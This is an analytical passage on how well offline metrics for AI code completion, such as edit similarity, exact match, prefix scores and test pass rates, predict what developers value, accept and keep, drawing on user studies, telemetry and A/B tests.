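The suggestions in both groups averaged about 70 characters. At five characters a second, typing that much takes 14 seconds, so 7 seconds of checking would use up half the time saved on typing, and 15 seconds would use up all of it. This calculation leaves out the time a suggestion can save in working out what to write. The study had no sessions without Copilot, so it can't show whether the programmers saved time overall.

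### Programmers' ratings of value and effort

Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison of surface scores with usefulness in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*. They recruited 49 professional programmers and excluded three who had answered unusually fast and done worse than chance at recognising equivalent code. The remaining 46 gave 552 ratings of 290 Python functions, which five models had written for HumanEval problems.

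Each programmer saw the task, its unit tests, a model's solution and the reference solution. They first judged whether the two solutions were equivalent, without knowing which was the model's. Since the reference was correct, the researchers treated this judgment as the perceived accuracy of the model's solution. The programmers then learned which solution was the model's, and rated how useful it would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to turn it into a correct solution similar to the reference. All three scales had five points, and a high score on the effort scale meant little effort.

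| Measure | Correlation with rated value |
|---|---|
| Rated effort (high means little effort) | 0.94 |
| Perceived accuracy | 0.87 |
| Tests and edit similarity combined | 0.70 |
| Passing the tests | 0.61 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 |
| BLEU | 0.36 |

Functions that passed the tests were usually valuable, but many that failed were valuable too. Of the 77 that passed, only 2 (3%) were rated below "somewhat useful". Of the 213 that failed, 90 (42%) were rated at least somewhat useful. In the paper's example, a function for counting even and odd numbers fails its tests, but a programmer can fix it by taking the absolute value of the input.

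Researchers usually recommend edit similarity for estimating the effort of turning a completion into something close to the reference, but it did worse at this than might be expected. Its correlation with the programmers' ratings of that effort was only about 0.5, compared with 0.62 for passing the tests. One likely reason is that working code needs no repair even if it looks nothing like the reference, as with A.

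The combined score in the table is the researchers' attempt to fix this:

$$\text{combined} = \min(1,\ \text{pass} + \text{edit similarity})$$

Pass is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Code that passes gets full marks however it is written, and code that fails gets partial credit for resembling the reference. In the Java example, A now gets 1, but B still gets 0.96 and C 0.76. The combined score corrects the ranking of A but still ranks B, which has a hidden fault, above C, which is visibly unfinished.

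The ratings show a similar weakness. Among functions that failed the tests, those with low edit similarity mostly received low ratings for value, while the ratings for those with high edit similarity were spread fairly evenly over the scale. Edit similarity therefore gave little indication of which nearly right solutions the programmers would find useful.

The correlation of 0.94 between value and effort is weaker evidence than it looks. The same person gave both ratings, one after the other, and someone who had just called a solution useful might be inclined to say it needed little work. Raters also only estimated the effort, without repairing anything. The reference was on the screen, so a fault such as `!=` would have been much easier to spot than in an editor, where the developer has no correct answer to compare with. The effort ratings therefore mostly reflect T_fix and include little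 of T_find.

The programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues had to repair the completions themselves, and they were less enthusiastic. Their average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. This difference is what we would expect if people who only look at a completion underestimate the work of finding its faults, though different tasks and questions could explain some of it.

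The choice of problems also affects the percentages. Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many cases where the tests and edit similarity disagreed. They selected 20 problems where the largest model's code passed but had low similarity, 20 where it failed but had high similarity, and 20 where the two measures agreed. In the whole benchmark, the measures agreed on about 70% of problems. This selection probably raises the 42%, because it includes unusually many near misses, and probably lowers the correlation between edit similarity and value.

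The models were early versions of Codex and CodeGen, and they wrote whole functions rather than single lines. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The finding that failed code can be valuable is more reliable for today's tools than the exact figures are.

### What developers do after accepting

The usual argument for edit similarity is that developers accept code that is roughly right and then fix it. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) tracked 5,831 completions accepted by 1,141 developers. The completions came from models of 2024 and early 2025, through a Visual Studio Code extension that saved the file whenever the developer paused. The median completion was 97 characters long.

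Many developers did not repair the code. They abandoned 31% of completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. At the end of the recorded period, most completions were either almost intact or almost gone. Some developers tried to adapt the code first and then gave up. When the first edit only changed names or values, the next edit removed the completion 23% of the time.

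The researchers used a language model to sort the edits into four types. In a sample, its labels matched human labels 94% of the time.

| Type of edit | Share of saved versions | Average time after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the completion | 9% | 24 minutes |
| Improving quality, such as fixing syntax or adding comments | 14% | 28 minutes |
| Changing names or values | 10% | 49 minutes |
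| Changing what the code does | 56% | 59 minutes |

The 56% can't all be counted as repairs, because the group includes adding new methods, which a developer might do to code that was right from the start. The times measure the delay before an edit, not the time spent on it, so they don't directly estimate T_find or T_fix.

The pattern of keeping or deleting suggests that developers are less willing to repair completions than the argument for edit similarity assumes. If a developer soon deletes a completion, its similarity to some ideal version has no benefit, and the time spent reading it was wasted. However, the way Liang and colleagues cleaned the data may exaggerate the pattern. They dropped versions with a CodeBERTScore below 0.68 against the original completion, unless the code had disappeared entirely. This helped exclude unrelated code, but it could also exclude completions that a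 developer had kept and heavily rewritten.

A record of accepted completions doesn't include every use of them. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of students using a completion tool, found 71 cases in which a student typed at least part of a suggestion by hand. In 53 of them, the student changed the code immediately afterwards. The suggestion may still have helped these students decide what to write.

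### Leaving a gap instead of guessing

If finding a wrong token takes a lot of effort, a tool could leave a visible gap where its confidence is low. For the Java line, it might propose `return items.size() ▢ 0;`, with the cursor ready to jump to the gap. The developer would have to type the operator but wouldn't have to find a wrong one first.

An earlier system, *R-U-SURE?* (2023), could mark the uncertain parts of a suggestion or cut the suggestion short. It estimated how useful each version would be across a range of things the developer might intend. Cutting the Java line before the operator would produce completion C. An unfinished completion like C can therefore be a sensible choice, even though edit similarity ranks C below B.

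Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, trained models to leave such gaps, which they call placeholders. They began with 3 million logged interactions. In 61% of them, the developer either edited the suggestion after accepting it, or rejected it and then wrote code that was more than 80% similar. In one example from a web application, the surrounding code doesn't determine the address of a page or the type of request it accepts, so the trained model leaves both blank and writes the rest of the line.

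Their cost model treats each token separately. A correct token costs nothing, a wrong one costs C_error, and a gap costs C_gap. If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, guessing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_error. Leaving a gap is therefore cheaper when:

$$p < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{gap}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If filling a gap takes 65% as much effort as correcting an error, the model should leave a gap whenever its best guess is less than 35% likely to be right. If the two take equal effort, it should always guess. The researchers also state the rule in terms of entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probabilities are spread, but that version assumes all the candidates are equally likely. If one candidate has a probability of 50% and fifty others share the rest, the entropy is high, but the model should still guess because 50% is above the 35% threshold.

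In the model, an error is always worse than a gap. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for near misses, since correcting a typing mistake can be faster than filling in the whole token, but they argue that errors in places of high uncertainty are usually more serious. How bad an error is also depends on how visible it is. A misspelled name that the compiler reports may be less trouble than a gap, while a reversed comparison may be far more trouble.

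For training, the researchers compared suggestions with what developers finally wrote and put gaps where the two differed. To discourage both wrong guesses and unnecessary gaps, they then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from a score. On 523 test items where human annotators had confirmed that a gap was needed, the trained models had an editing cost 19% to 50% lower than the original models.

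Most of that reduction may have little to do with gaps. The researchers also trained one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, on the developers' final code without any gaps.

| Training | Editing cost on the test items |
|---|---|
| No further training | 60.8 |
| Developers' final code, no gaps | 39.3 |
| Examples with gaps | 37.7 |
| Examples with gaps, then reinforcement learning | 36.4 |

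Training without gaps achieved 88% of the total reduction. However, the quantity being reduced is 1 minus edit similarity, which leaves out the work of finding errors, the main thing that gaps should save. If the gap counts as one character, `return items.size() ▢ 0;` has an edit similarity of 0.92 to the reference, so by this measure it is twice as bad as B (0.08 against 0.04), even though the gap is obvious and B's error is hard to see.

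Better evidence comes from a test with 1.8 million real interactions, in which developers used either a model that always guessed or one that could leave gaps. Developers spent an average of 3.28 seconds reading and editing each completion from the model that always guessed, and 2.26 seconds with the model that could leave gaps. The average number of cursor movements and edits was also lower with gaps, at 3.1 instead of 4.9. The completions with gaps were slightly longer, so the saving didn't come from proposing less code. The test measured what developers did, and the reading time includes at least some of the effort of finding faults.

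Even so, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the gaps. If the model that always guessed lacked the extra training on developers' code, some of the saving probably came from better guesses, as in the offline results. Zhu and colleagues also divide the two groups' averages to estimate that correcting a gap takes 63% to 69% as much effort as correcting an error. But both averages may include completions that needed no correction, so the ratio compares the two systems overall, not a single gap with a single error. Any mistake a developer overlooked would also have reduced the editing time, because the work of finding it would come later.

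## When is a correct or equivalent completion still no help?

Suppose a formal checker proved that `return items.isEmpty();` is equivalent to the line a developer was about to write. In the earlier account of time saved, the repair time would then be zero. The developer would still have to read the completion and, without seeing the proof, decide whether it is right. The completion could also clash with the rest of the project, run slowly, or appear while the developer is busy.

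### Checking code that turns out to be right

Developers find out whether a completion is correct by checking it, so the 22% of session time that Mozannar and colleagues recorded as checking includes time spent on correct completions. Their programmers spent just over half of the session on activities that exist only because of Copilot, such as checking completions, waiting for them, and writing comments to steer them. These figures describe Copilot in August 2022, and 11 of the 21 programmers had never used it before.

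Newer surveys suggest that checking is still a burden. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports a two-round survey of developers. In the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code, but reviewing was the only one of six tasks for which the average answer didn't indicate a time saving.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking for a more direct measurement while 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Human developers wrote all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

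Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had the label. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 for one six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short code. Participants' eye movements across the code were the same length with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading.

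This suggests that even a completion identical to the developer's intended code could take longer to check than the same code from a colleague. However, the label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing it with the code. Reviewing a file is also slower and more deliberate than glancing at a suggested line while typing.

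### Accepting without checking

A developer who accepts every completion avoids the work of checking but also accepts the wrong ones. *To Tab or Not to Tab* tested this with 55 students in an introductory Java course, who had up to an hour to solve a programming problem. A tool called Clover suggested one line at a time. The researchers secretly planted some suggestions that contradicted what the student was trying to do, such as `count--` where the program needed `count++`. A student who accepted a planted line failed that attention check.

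Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more of the checks (correlation 0.73). Those who paused longer before acting tended to fail fewer, but that correlation was weaker (−0.26) and could be due to chance with only 55 students.

The 0.73 is partly due to overlap between the two measures, because accepting a planted line with Tab counts towards both, and a student who accepts everything fails every check. Still, it suggests that acceptance depended heavily on the student's habits as well as on the quality of the suggestion. An accepted completion is therefore weak evidence that anyone judged it correct.

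Failing the checks was only weakly related to passing the final tests (−0.17). Students who acted quickly ran their programs more often, so some may have relied on running the code to find errors. They would then have checked suggestions after accepting them, and the time to accept a suggestion wouldn't include that work.

Working developers report similar habits. Only 25% of the 116 people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Almost all had accepted code that later proved to have a subtle bug, but those who read more carefully reported this less often (correlation −0.53). About half of those with more than seven years of experience said they read every line, compared with 10% to 13% in the less experienced groups. Experienced developers may therefore spend more time checking correct completions, although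 they may also read faster.

### Equivalent code in an unexpected form

A developer who expects `items.size() == 0` will probably recognise `items.isEmpty()` at once. For an ordinary Java list, `!items.iterator().hasNext()` returns the same result, but many developers would have to stop and work out why.

In *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024), Bergum, Maurer and colleagues measured how much confusing forms of code hinder readers. They asked 24 people to work out the output of 72 short programs. Half of the programs contained a pattern known to confuse readers, such as an `else` indented as if it belonged to a different `if`, and the other half used a clearer form. Different people saw the confusing and clearer forms of each program.

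People took an average of 12.2 seconds on the confusing programs and 11.2 on the clear ones. Accuracy differed more, with people giving the right output for 70% of the confusing programs and 88% of the clear ones. A developer who misreads a correct completion might reject it, or accept it and write the next line based on a false assumption. Most equivalent completions would be less confusing than these examples, which the researchers chose because they mislead people.

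### Speed, threads and conventions

Two pieces of code can be equivalent and still run at very different speeds. In the earlier example, when n is a billion, `n * (n + 1) // 2` needs three arithmetic operations and `sum(range(n + 1))` needs about a billion. A unit test that uses n = 10 wouldn't reveal the difference.

Code can also behave the same in one thread but differently when several threads run at once. Here are two ways to store a value only if its key is missing from a shared Java map:

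```java
map.putIfAbsent(key, value);
```

```java
if (!map.containsKey(key)) map.put(key, value);
```

With one thread and a map that doesn't allow null values, the two versions leave the map in the same state. With two threads, both could run the second version's check before either stores a value, and the later value would then overwrite the earlier one. The first version prevents this in a `ConcurrentHashMap` by checking and storing in a single step. Both versions would pass ordinary unit tests, which use one thread.

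A correct completion can also break a project's conventions, such as a standard way to report errors or a preferred library. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how much tests can leave out. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers judge changes that AI agents had written for a benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. METR notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

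Conventions explain only some of these rejections. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers' reasons included poor style and ignoring project standards, but also damage to existing code and basic functional errors. Many of the changes were therefore wrong in ways the tests had missed.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) separated style from correctness by running automatic style checks only on programs that had passed all their tests. In OCaml, 63% of GPT-3.5's working programs broke none of the rules, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 has worse style, because if it solved harder problems, its working programs may have been longer, with more places to break a rule. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) did find that programs that passed their tests tended to be longer than those that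 failed.

Breaking a style rule may cause a developer very little trouble. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) ran automatic checks on code, and most of the problems they found were warnings and convention violations, which may not stop the code from running. The model with the best score for code structure did worst on the tests, so a style score can't replace a test of correctness.

### Does resembling the reference have value of its own?

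Conventions matter, which is an argument for surface scores. Tests can't measure how well a completion fits in, but the reference shows how a developer on that project chose to write the code, so a completion that resembles it is more likely to fit in.

*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found evidence that developers favour familiar forms. Most would write `i = i + 1`, for example, although `i = 1 + i` does the same thing. The researchers trained a simple language model on Java projects, then swapped the two sides of additions and multiplications in other projects. The model gave the original versions about 1.7 times the probability of the swapped ones. When it could also learn from patterns in nearby code, the ratio rose to 8, which suggests that many of these preferences are local.

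The researchers then showed pairs of equivalent lines to 60 people who had passed a short Java test. The participants chose the line that the model rated as more familiar 61.9% of the time, a modest majority given that the researchers had picked pairs with large differences in familiarity. Agreement depended on the kind of change. A majority of participants agreed with the model on 80% of the pairs with reversed comparisons, but only half of those with added brackets.

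However, programmers who prefer familiar code won't always prefer the reference. When the model ranked the rewritten line above the developer's original, participants tended to prefer the rewritten line, with odds of about 1.8 to 1. In our example, the developer wrote `items.size() == 0`, but Java style checkers often recommend `items.isEmpty()` instead. Exact match would reject this more conventional line because it differs from what the developer wrote.

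Resemblance to the reference is probably most informative among completions that already pass their tests, where a low similarity score can't be due to an error that the tests detect. The combined score that Dibia and colleagues proposed gives every passing completion full marks, so it doesn't reflect how closely each one resembles the reference. A low similarity score could still mean that the completion is better written than the reference, so someone would have to check whether developers prefer completions that resemble the reference.

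### The right code at the wrong moment

Developers may keep typing while the model generates a completion, which doesn't happen in a benchmark. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 31% of the completions generated by the cloud service of JetBrains, which makes code editors, appear on screen. Many of the others no longer fit the text before the cursor by the time they are ready. Developers accept 31% of those that do appear, so only about one in ten generated completions is accepted.

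Whether developers accept a completion also depends on what they are doing. The programmers in the 2022 Copilot study accepted 58% of completions they had been waiting for, 31% of those that appeared after they wrote new code, and 17% of those that appeared after they edited code they had written themselves. Some of this difference may reflect the quality of the completions, because a model may do better where people choose to wait for it.

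A completion can also extend code that the developer is about to delete. Suppose a developer moves the cursor into an old loop to replace it with a library call, and the tool correctly fills in the loop's next line. A benchmark made from finished code can't include this case, because the deleted loop isn't there to supply a reference.

In *EditFlow*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied timing by replaying 50 sets of changes to Python projects one edit at a time. At each step, they asked the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code what to edit next. The researchers had labeled which edits would naturally follow which, and they sorted the suggestions using those labels.

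| Suggested edit | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the change and a natural next step | 28.2% | 34.2% |
| Part of the change but too early | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Would undo an edit already made | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Not part of the change | 55.5% | 51.2% |

Of the correct edits each tool proposed, meaning those the developer still had to make, 26% of Cursor's and 19% of Claude Code's came too early. The last row may include reasonable alternatives because the comparison, much like exact match, treats the developer's actual change as the correct answer. Timing is probably a bigger problem for these tools than for completion at the cursor, because they can propose edits anywhere in a project.

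In a separate test with 32 developers, a filter that held back edits unrelated to the previous one made people 25% faster on three editing tasks. The filter could also hide irrelevant edits, so we can't attribute all the time saved to better timing.

### Showing fewer completions

de Moor and colleagues tested whether software could predict which completions developers would reject. They built two kinds of control model. A trigger model decides whether to request a completion at all, using information such as how fast the developer is typing. A filter model decides whether to display a finished completion, and can also use information about the completion itself. Both learned from logs in which accepted completions counted as good and ignored or rejected ones as bad.

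The released models combined many small decision trees, which run quickly. The researchers also tried a language model that could use the surrounding code, but didn't release it because of concerns about speed and privacy.

They then compared users with and without each control model. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed completions that users accepted. The cancel rate counts only clear dismissals, such as pressing Escape or moving the cursor away. The third measure is the share of all written characters that came from completions. The table shows relative changes, and brackets mark those that were not statistically significant.

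| Control model | Users | Acceptance rate | Cancel rate | Share of code from completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −36.7% | (−9.6%) |
| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | (−15.5%) | (−14.0%) |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | (−35.0%) | (−13.9%) |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

An acceptance rate can rise simply because fewer completions appear. If accepted completions stayed the same length and people wrote the same amount of code, the filter results imply that users saw 35% to 42% fewer completions and accepted 10% to 14% fewer. This estimate is rough because the changes in the last column could be due to chance, but it suggests users would have rejected most of the hidden completions anyway.

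The filter's results don't show how many of those completions were correct. The filter also applied fixed rules, such as hiding code that wouldn't compile, so some of the improvement came from removing plainly faulty completions. The trigger model is better evidence about timing because it runs before any completion exists. Its small benefits suggest that the situation alone helps predict whether a completion will be welcome, although the same signals may also identify places where the completion model tends to be wrong.

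Both groups in the trigger experiment already had a filter, which left less room for improvement. The trigger blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. The researchers attribute this difference to users changing how they worked, which created more opportunities for completions. A test on stored logs would miss this effect because the developer's next actions are already fixed in the logs.

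## Do offline scores predict how developers respond to a working tool?

An offline benchmark hides code at places that a researcher or a program has chosen. Developers want help at other places, in code that is still unfinished, so a model can do well on the benchmark and badly in the editor. A company that runs a completion tool can measure the difference by logging what the model proposed and what the developer did next.

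### Hidden code and real requests

In *When Code Completion Fails*, Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues (2019) compared names that developers had completed with random tokens hidden in the same C# files. The 15,245 names came from 66 developers, who had inserted them from the completion list in Microsoft's Visual Studio. Punctuation made up 57% of the random tokens, but the developers had completed only names. This is partly because Visual Studio doesn't offer to complete punctuation, which would save little typing anyway.

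Real requests were also harder to predict when the researchers hid only names. Their best model scored 0.67 on randomly chosen names but 0.44 on names developers had completed. Each prediction scores 1 if the right name is first in the model's list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Calls to methods defined in the same project made up more than a quarter of the real completions and were harder to predict than calls to outside libraries.

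The slowest 10% of completions accounted for more than half of the time developers spent on completion, and the model scored only about 0.19 on slow completions. A benchmark that counts every item equally gives little weight to the cases where developers most need help.

A benchmark made from finished code can even give the wrong model a higher score. In *Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets* (Aye, Kim and Li, 2020), researchers at Facebook trained the same kind of model twice, once on the company's finished code and once on completions its programmers had accepted. They tested both versions on both kinds of data. The table shows how often each model's first choice was right.

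| Training data | Tested on finished code | Tested on accepted completions |
|---|---|---|
| Finished code | 46.2% | 20.3% |
| Accepted completions | 31.9% | 33.1% |

Aye and colleagues compared the versions in practice with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user a version of the tool. Programmers who had the version trained on accepted completions accepted 6.2% more suggestions per day, even though that version had scored much lower in the test on finished code.

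Testing on accepted completions ranked the two versions correctly but greatly overstated the benefit, with the better version right 63% more often. One likely reason is that the editor listed the remaining names alphabetically under the model's top choices, so programmers could still find the right name when the model missed it. The researchers stopped each A/B test once the difference was significant at the 90% level, which makes a false positive more likely. However, a much simpler model trained in the same two ways gave a similar result, with 5.7% more suggestions accepted.

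Both of these tools proposed one name at a time. Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models for Code Completion*, studied whole lines with Code4Me, an editor extension that showed suggestions from three models. More than 1,200 people used it over a year, producing over 600,000 completions that the researchers could score. They scored them with ROUGE-L, a surface measure based on the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The best model, InCoder, scored more than 60 out of 100 offline, but no higher than 40 in any programming language in real use.

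Finished code has a tidier structure than code in progress. The researchers' offline tests hid everything from a chosen point to the end of the line. Of the 1,690 real requests they inspected, 52% had code to the right of the cursor that the completion had to fit. In 21%, a correct completion would also have required changes to that code. Some requests came in the middle of a name or after a typing mistake.

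The offline tests ranked the three models in the same order as real use did. But two rankings of three models match by chance one time in six, and both rankings used ROUGE-L, so the agreement is mostly between two versions of the same score. Acceptance sometimes differed from ROUGE-L. For example, Java and Python had similar ROUGE-L scores, but developers accepted more completions in Java, perhaps because Java takes more typing.

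In the inspected requests, 605 of roughly 5,000 predictions exactly matched what developers went on to write, but the developers hadn't accepted them. Some of these developers may have taken the same text from a competing tool. Another 112 predictions, about 2%, were valid but differed from the developer's line, a rate close to the hand counts described earlier. For these models, unaccepted matches were about five times as common as valid completions that didn't match.

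### Longest common prefix

Researchers at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE compared several surface scores directly with what developers accepted. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics*, proposed scoring a completion by its longest common prefix with the reference. This is the number of characters that match from the start until the first difference. They also divide it by the length of the reference:

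$$\text{prefix share} = \frac{\text{length of longest common prefix}}{\text{length of reference}}$$

Their reasoning is that developers write from left to right, so they first check whether a completion begins correctly. Developers may accept one with a good start and rewrite the rest. The scores below are for the Java line `return items.size() == 0;`, which has 25 characters.

| Completion | Matching characters at the start | Prefix share | Edit similarity (characters) |
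|---|---|---|---|
| A: `return items.isEmpty();` | 13 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| B: `return items.size() != 0;` | 20 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| C: `return items.size()` | 19 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The prefix share gives B and C similar scores, which seems fairer than edit similarity's near-perfect score for B. But it still ranks the equivalent completion last, and it depends heavily on the first few characters. In the earlier example, the developer wrote `return bitmap;` and the model wrote `{return bitmap;}`, so the prefix share is 0 because the first character differs.

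The researchers logged 10,769 completions between 3 March and 24 April 2025. They counted a completion as adopted if the developer pressed Tab, then compared each day's adoption rate with that day's average scores. The correlation was 0.75 for the longest common prefix, 0.69 for the prefix share, and 0.65 for both ROUGE-L and exact match. They left BLEU out of this analysis, although they used it to compare versions of their own model.

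Exact match's correlation of 0.65 is encouraging but imprecise, and the prefix score's lead, at 0.75, is uncertain. The period covers only 53 days, and the researchers dropped days with fewer than 100 completions. Even with all 53 days, the 95% intervals would be about 0.46 to 0.78 for exact match and 0.60 to 0.85 for the prefix score.

Averaging by day is a bigger problem. Developers may write mostly routine code on some days, which a model predicts well and they readily accept, and do unfamiliar work on others, when both matches and acceptances are rare. The averages would then rise and fall together even if good completions scored no higher than bad ones on any given day.

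A small difference between days is enough to cause this. Suppose the kind of day accounts for 1% of the variation in both the score and adoption, and the other 99% is unrelated. For single completions, the correlation between the two would be 0.01. Averaging over 200 completions a day, about the number in ZTE's logs, removes most of the unrelated variation but leaves the daily differences, and the correlation rises to:

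$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99/200} \approx 0.67$$

This is an extreme case, and ZTE's data suggest that the real relationship is stronger. When the researchers grouped completions by score instead of by day, adoption generally rose with the prefix share and was highest for exact matches. Even so, a correlation across days doesn't show that developers would adopt more completions from a model with a higher score.

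### When the reference contains the suggestion

The grouped and daily results share another weakness. In an ordinary benchmark, the developer wrote the reference without seeing the model's completion, but the reference in ZTE's logs is the text the developer confirmed with Enter after seeing the suggestion. If the developer accepts the suggestion with Tab and then presses Enter, the suggestion becomes the reference.

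Suppose the tool proposes `return items.isEmpty();`. If the developer accepts it, that line becomes the reference and the completion is an exact match. If the developer ignores it and types `return items.size() == 0;`, the same completion scores 0 on exact match. The score depends on the developer's decision, so it is hardly independent evidence of what the developer would decide.

Exact match can correlate strongly with acceptance even when acceptance has nothing to do with the quality of the code. Suppose developers accept 30% of completions at random and never edit them, so every accepted completion matches the final code. Of the completions they reject, 10% happen to match what they type anyway. Exact match would then have a correlation of 0.85 with acceptance.

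This contamination may also favor the prefix score over exact match. If a developer accepts `return items.size()` and then types ` == 0;`, the longest common prefix with the final line is still all 19 characters of the completion, but exact match is 0. The prefix score can therefore reflect an acceptance even after the developer edits the end of the line, which could explain part of its lead over exact match.

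Code4Me has the same flaw in principle. Its reference is the line as it stands 30 seconds after the suggestion appeared, so any accepted completion that the developer leaves alone for that time will match it. *A User Evaluation of UniXcoder Using Statement Completion in a Real-World Setting* (de Weerdt, 2022) describes the delay in an early version of the tool as an arbitrary choice, long enough for a developer to correct an inaccurate suggestion.

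However, developers accepted only 4.9% of Code4Me's completions, so contamination has little effect on the overall scores. If accepted completions averaged 65 on ROUGE-L and all completions averaged 30, leaving out the accepted ones would lower the average only to 28. The effect could be somewhat larger, since a developer may read a suggestion and then type it by hand. In any case, contamination raises the scores from real use, so it can't explain why they were lower than the offline scores.

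When a developer accepts a completion, its text becomes part of the reference used to score it. This inflates the scores much more when Izadi and colleagues look at accepted completions separately than when they look at all completions. Accepted completions scored between 50 and 80 on ROUGE-L in most languages, compared with 20 to 40 for completions in general. Some of that difference must come from developers choosing better completions, but some comes only from the accepted text being in the reference.

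A cleaner test would withhold suggestions from a random share of requests and use the code developers wrote in those cases as the references. A company could score several models against those references and compare the scores with how often developers accepted each model's suggestions on the remaining requests.

### Four versions of a model at ByteDance

Comparing different models is closer to how researchers use benchmarks. *RepoMasterEval* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of a completion model that a company was developing. The researchers hid 288 pieces of code in Python and TypeScript projects and ran unit tests on the completed files, adding tests where the existing ones had missed deliberate errors. Over one month, they compared the pass rates with the share of suggestions users accepted.

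The company kept the actual figures confidential, so the table shows only changes from the first version, 1.0.

| Measure | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python pass rate | −0.9% | +6.3% | +5.1% |
| Python acceptance | −0.1% | +1.4% | +1.2% |
| TypeScript pass rate | +5.2% | +5.2% | +8.1% |
| TypeScript acceptance | +1.2% | +1.7% | +3.9% |
| HumanEval pass rate | +0.8% | −8.9% | −14.8% |

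From each version to the next, acceptance moved in the same direction as the pass rate on the new benchmark. HumanEval scores would have misled the company, because they fell sharply while acceptance rose. HumanEval problems describe the task in words and ask for a whole function, rather than for code to fill a gap in a project. In the same study, further training to follow instructions raised DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score from 48% to 76% but lowered its pass rate on the new Python items from 41% to 33%. The further-trained version tended to keep writing after it had filled the gap.

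The agreement with acceptance is encouraging, but it rests on only three version changes in each language. Wu and colleagues don't report how many users were involved or whether any difference was significant, and a change of 0.1% could easily be noise. The company also released the versions one after another, so acceptance may have changed for reasons other than the model. Since the benchmark uses tests, the results support testing completions in realistic projects but provide no evidence for exact match or BLEU.

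### Twenty experiments with GitHub Copilot

In November 2026, Microsoft published a much larger set of comparisons. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes a model that proposes completions at the cursor and edits elsewhere in the code. The teams developed it in two phases. In the first, they built a model for edits that worked alongside an existing completion model. In the second, they trained the new model to do both jobs. They started A/B tests of 24 candidate models and completed 20.

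They used five offline benchmarks to choose candidates, and none of these is plain BLEU or exact match.

| Benchmark | How it evaluates a model |
|---|---|
| Simulation Tests | Replays recorded editing sessions and compares the model's suggestions with ones that people have labelled good, acceptable or bad |
| Augmented HumanEval | Hides part of a short program and runs unit tests on the completed code |
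| Output View Kind | Counts the kinds of suggestion a model makes and how often it suggests nothing |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation | Asks an LLM judge to assess suggestions, given how a developer responded to an earlier suggestion in the same place |
| Qualitative Must-Haves | Asks an LLM judge to check 19 cases that represent known failures |

Matching has a small role in the Simulation Tests. A suggestion that matches a labelled one gets that suggestion's score, and an LLM judge scores the rest, so an equivalent line with different wording can get credit. A match can score 0 if the labelled suggestion is bad.

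The teams then checked whether users responded better to candidates with better offline scores. The table shows some of the rank correlations. Retained characters are those from accepted suggestions that were still in the code five minutes later.

| Offline score | Response in the editor | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
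| Augmented HumanEval, several lines | Retained characters | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, acceptances per rejection | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, acceptances per rejection | Retained characters | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Qualitative Must-Haves | Suggestions accepted | Too few results | 0.07 |

Candidates with higher totals on the Simulation Tests tended to have more suggestions dismissed. They also tended to show more suggestions (0.52 and 0.65), which gives a model more chances to earn points on this benchmark but also gives users more to dismiss.

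The Pseudo-Online Evaluation was better at predicting dismissals. Candidates for which the judge predicted a higher ratio of acceptances to rejections had fewer suggestions dismissed in both phases. But this ratio had no consistent relationship with how much code users kept, so a benchmark that predicts one kind of response may not predict another.

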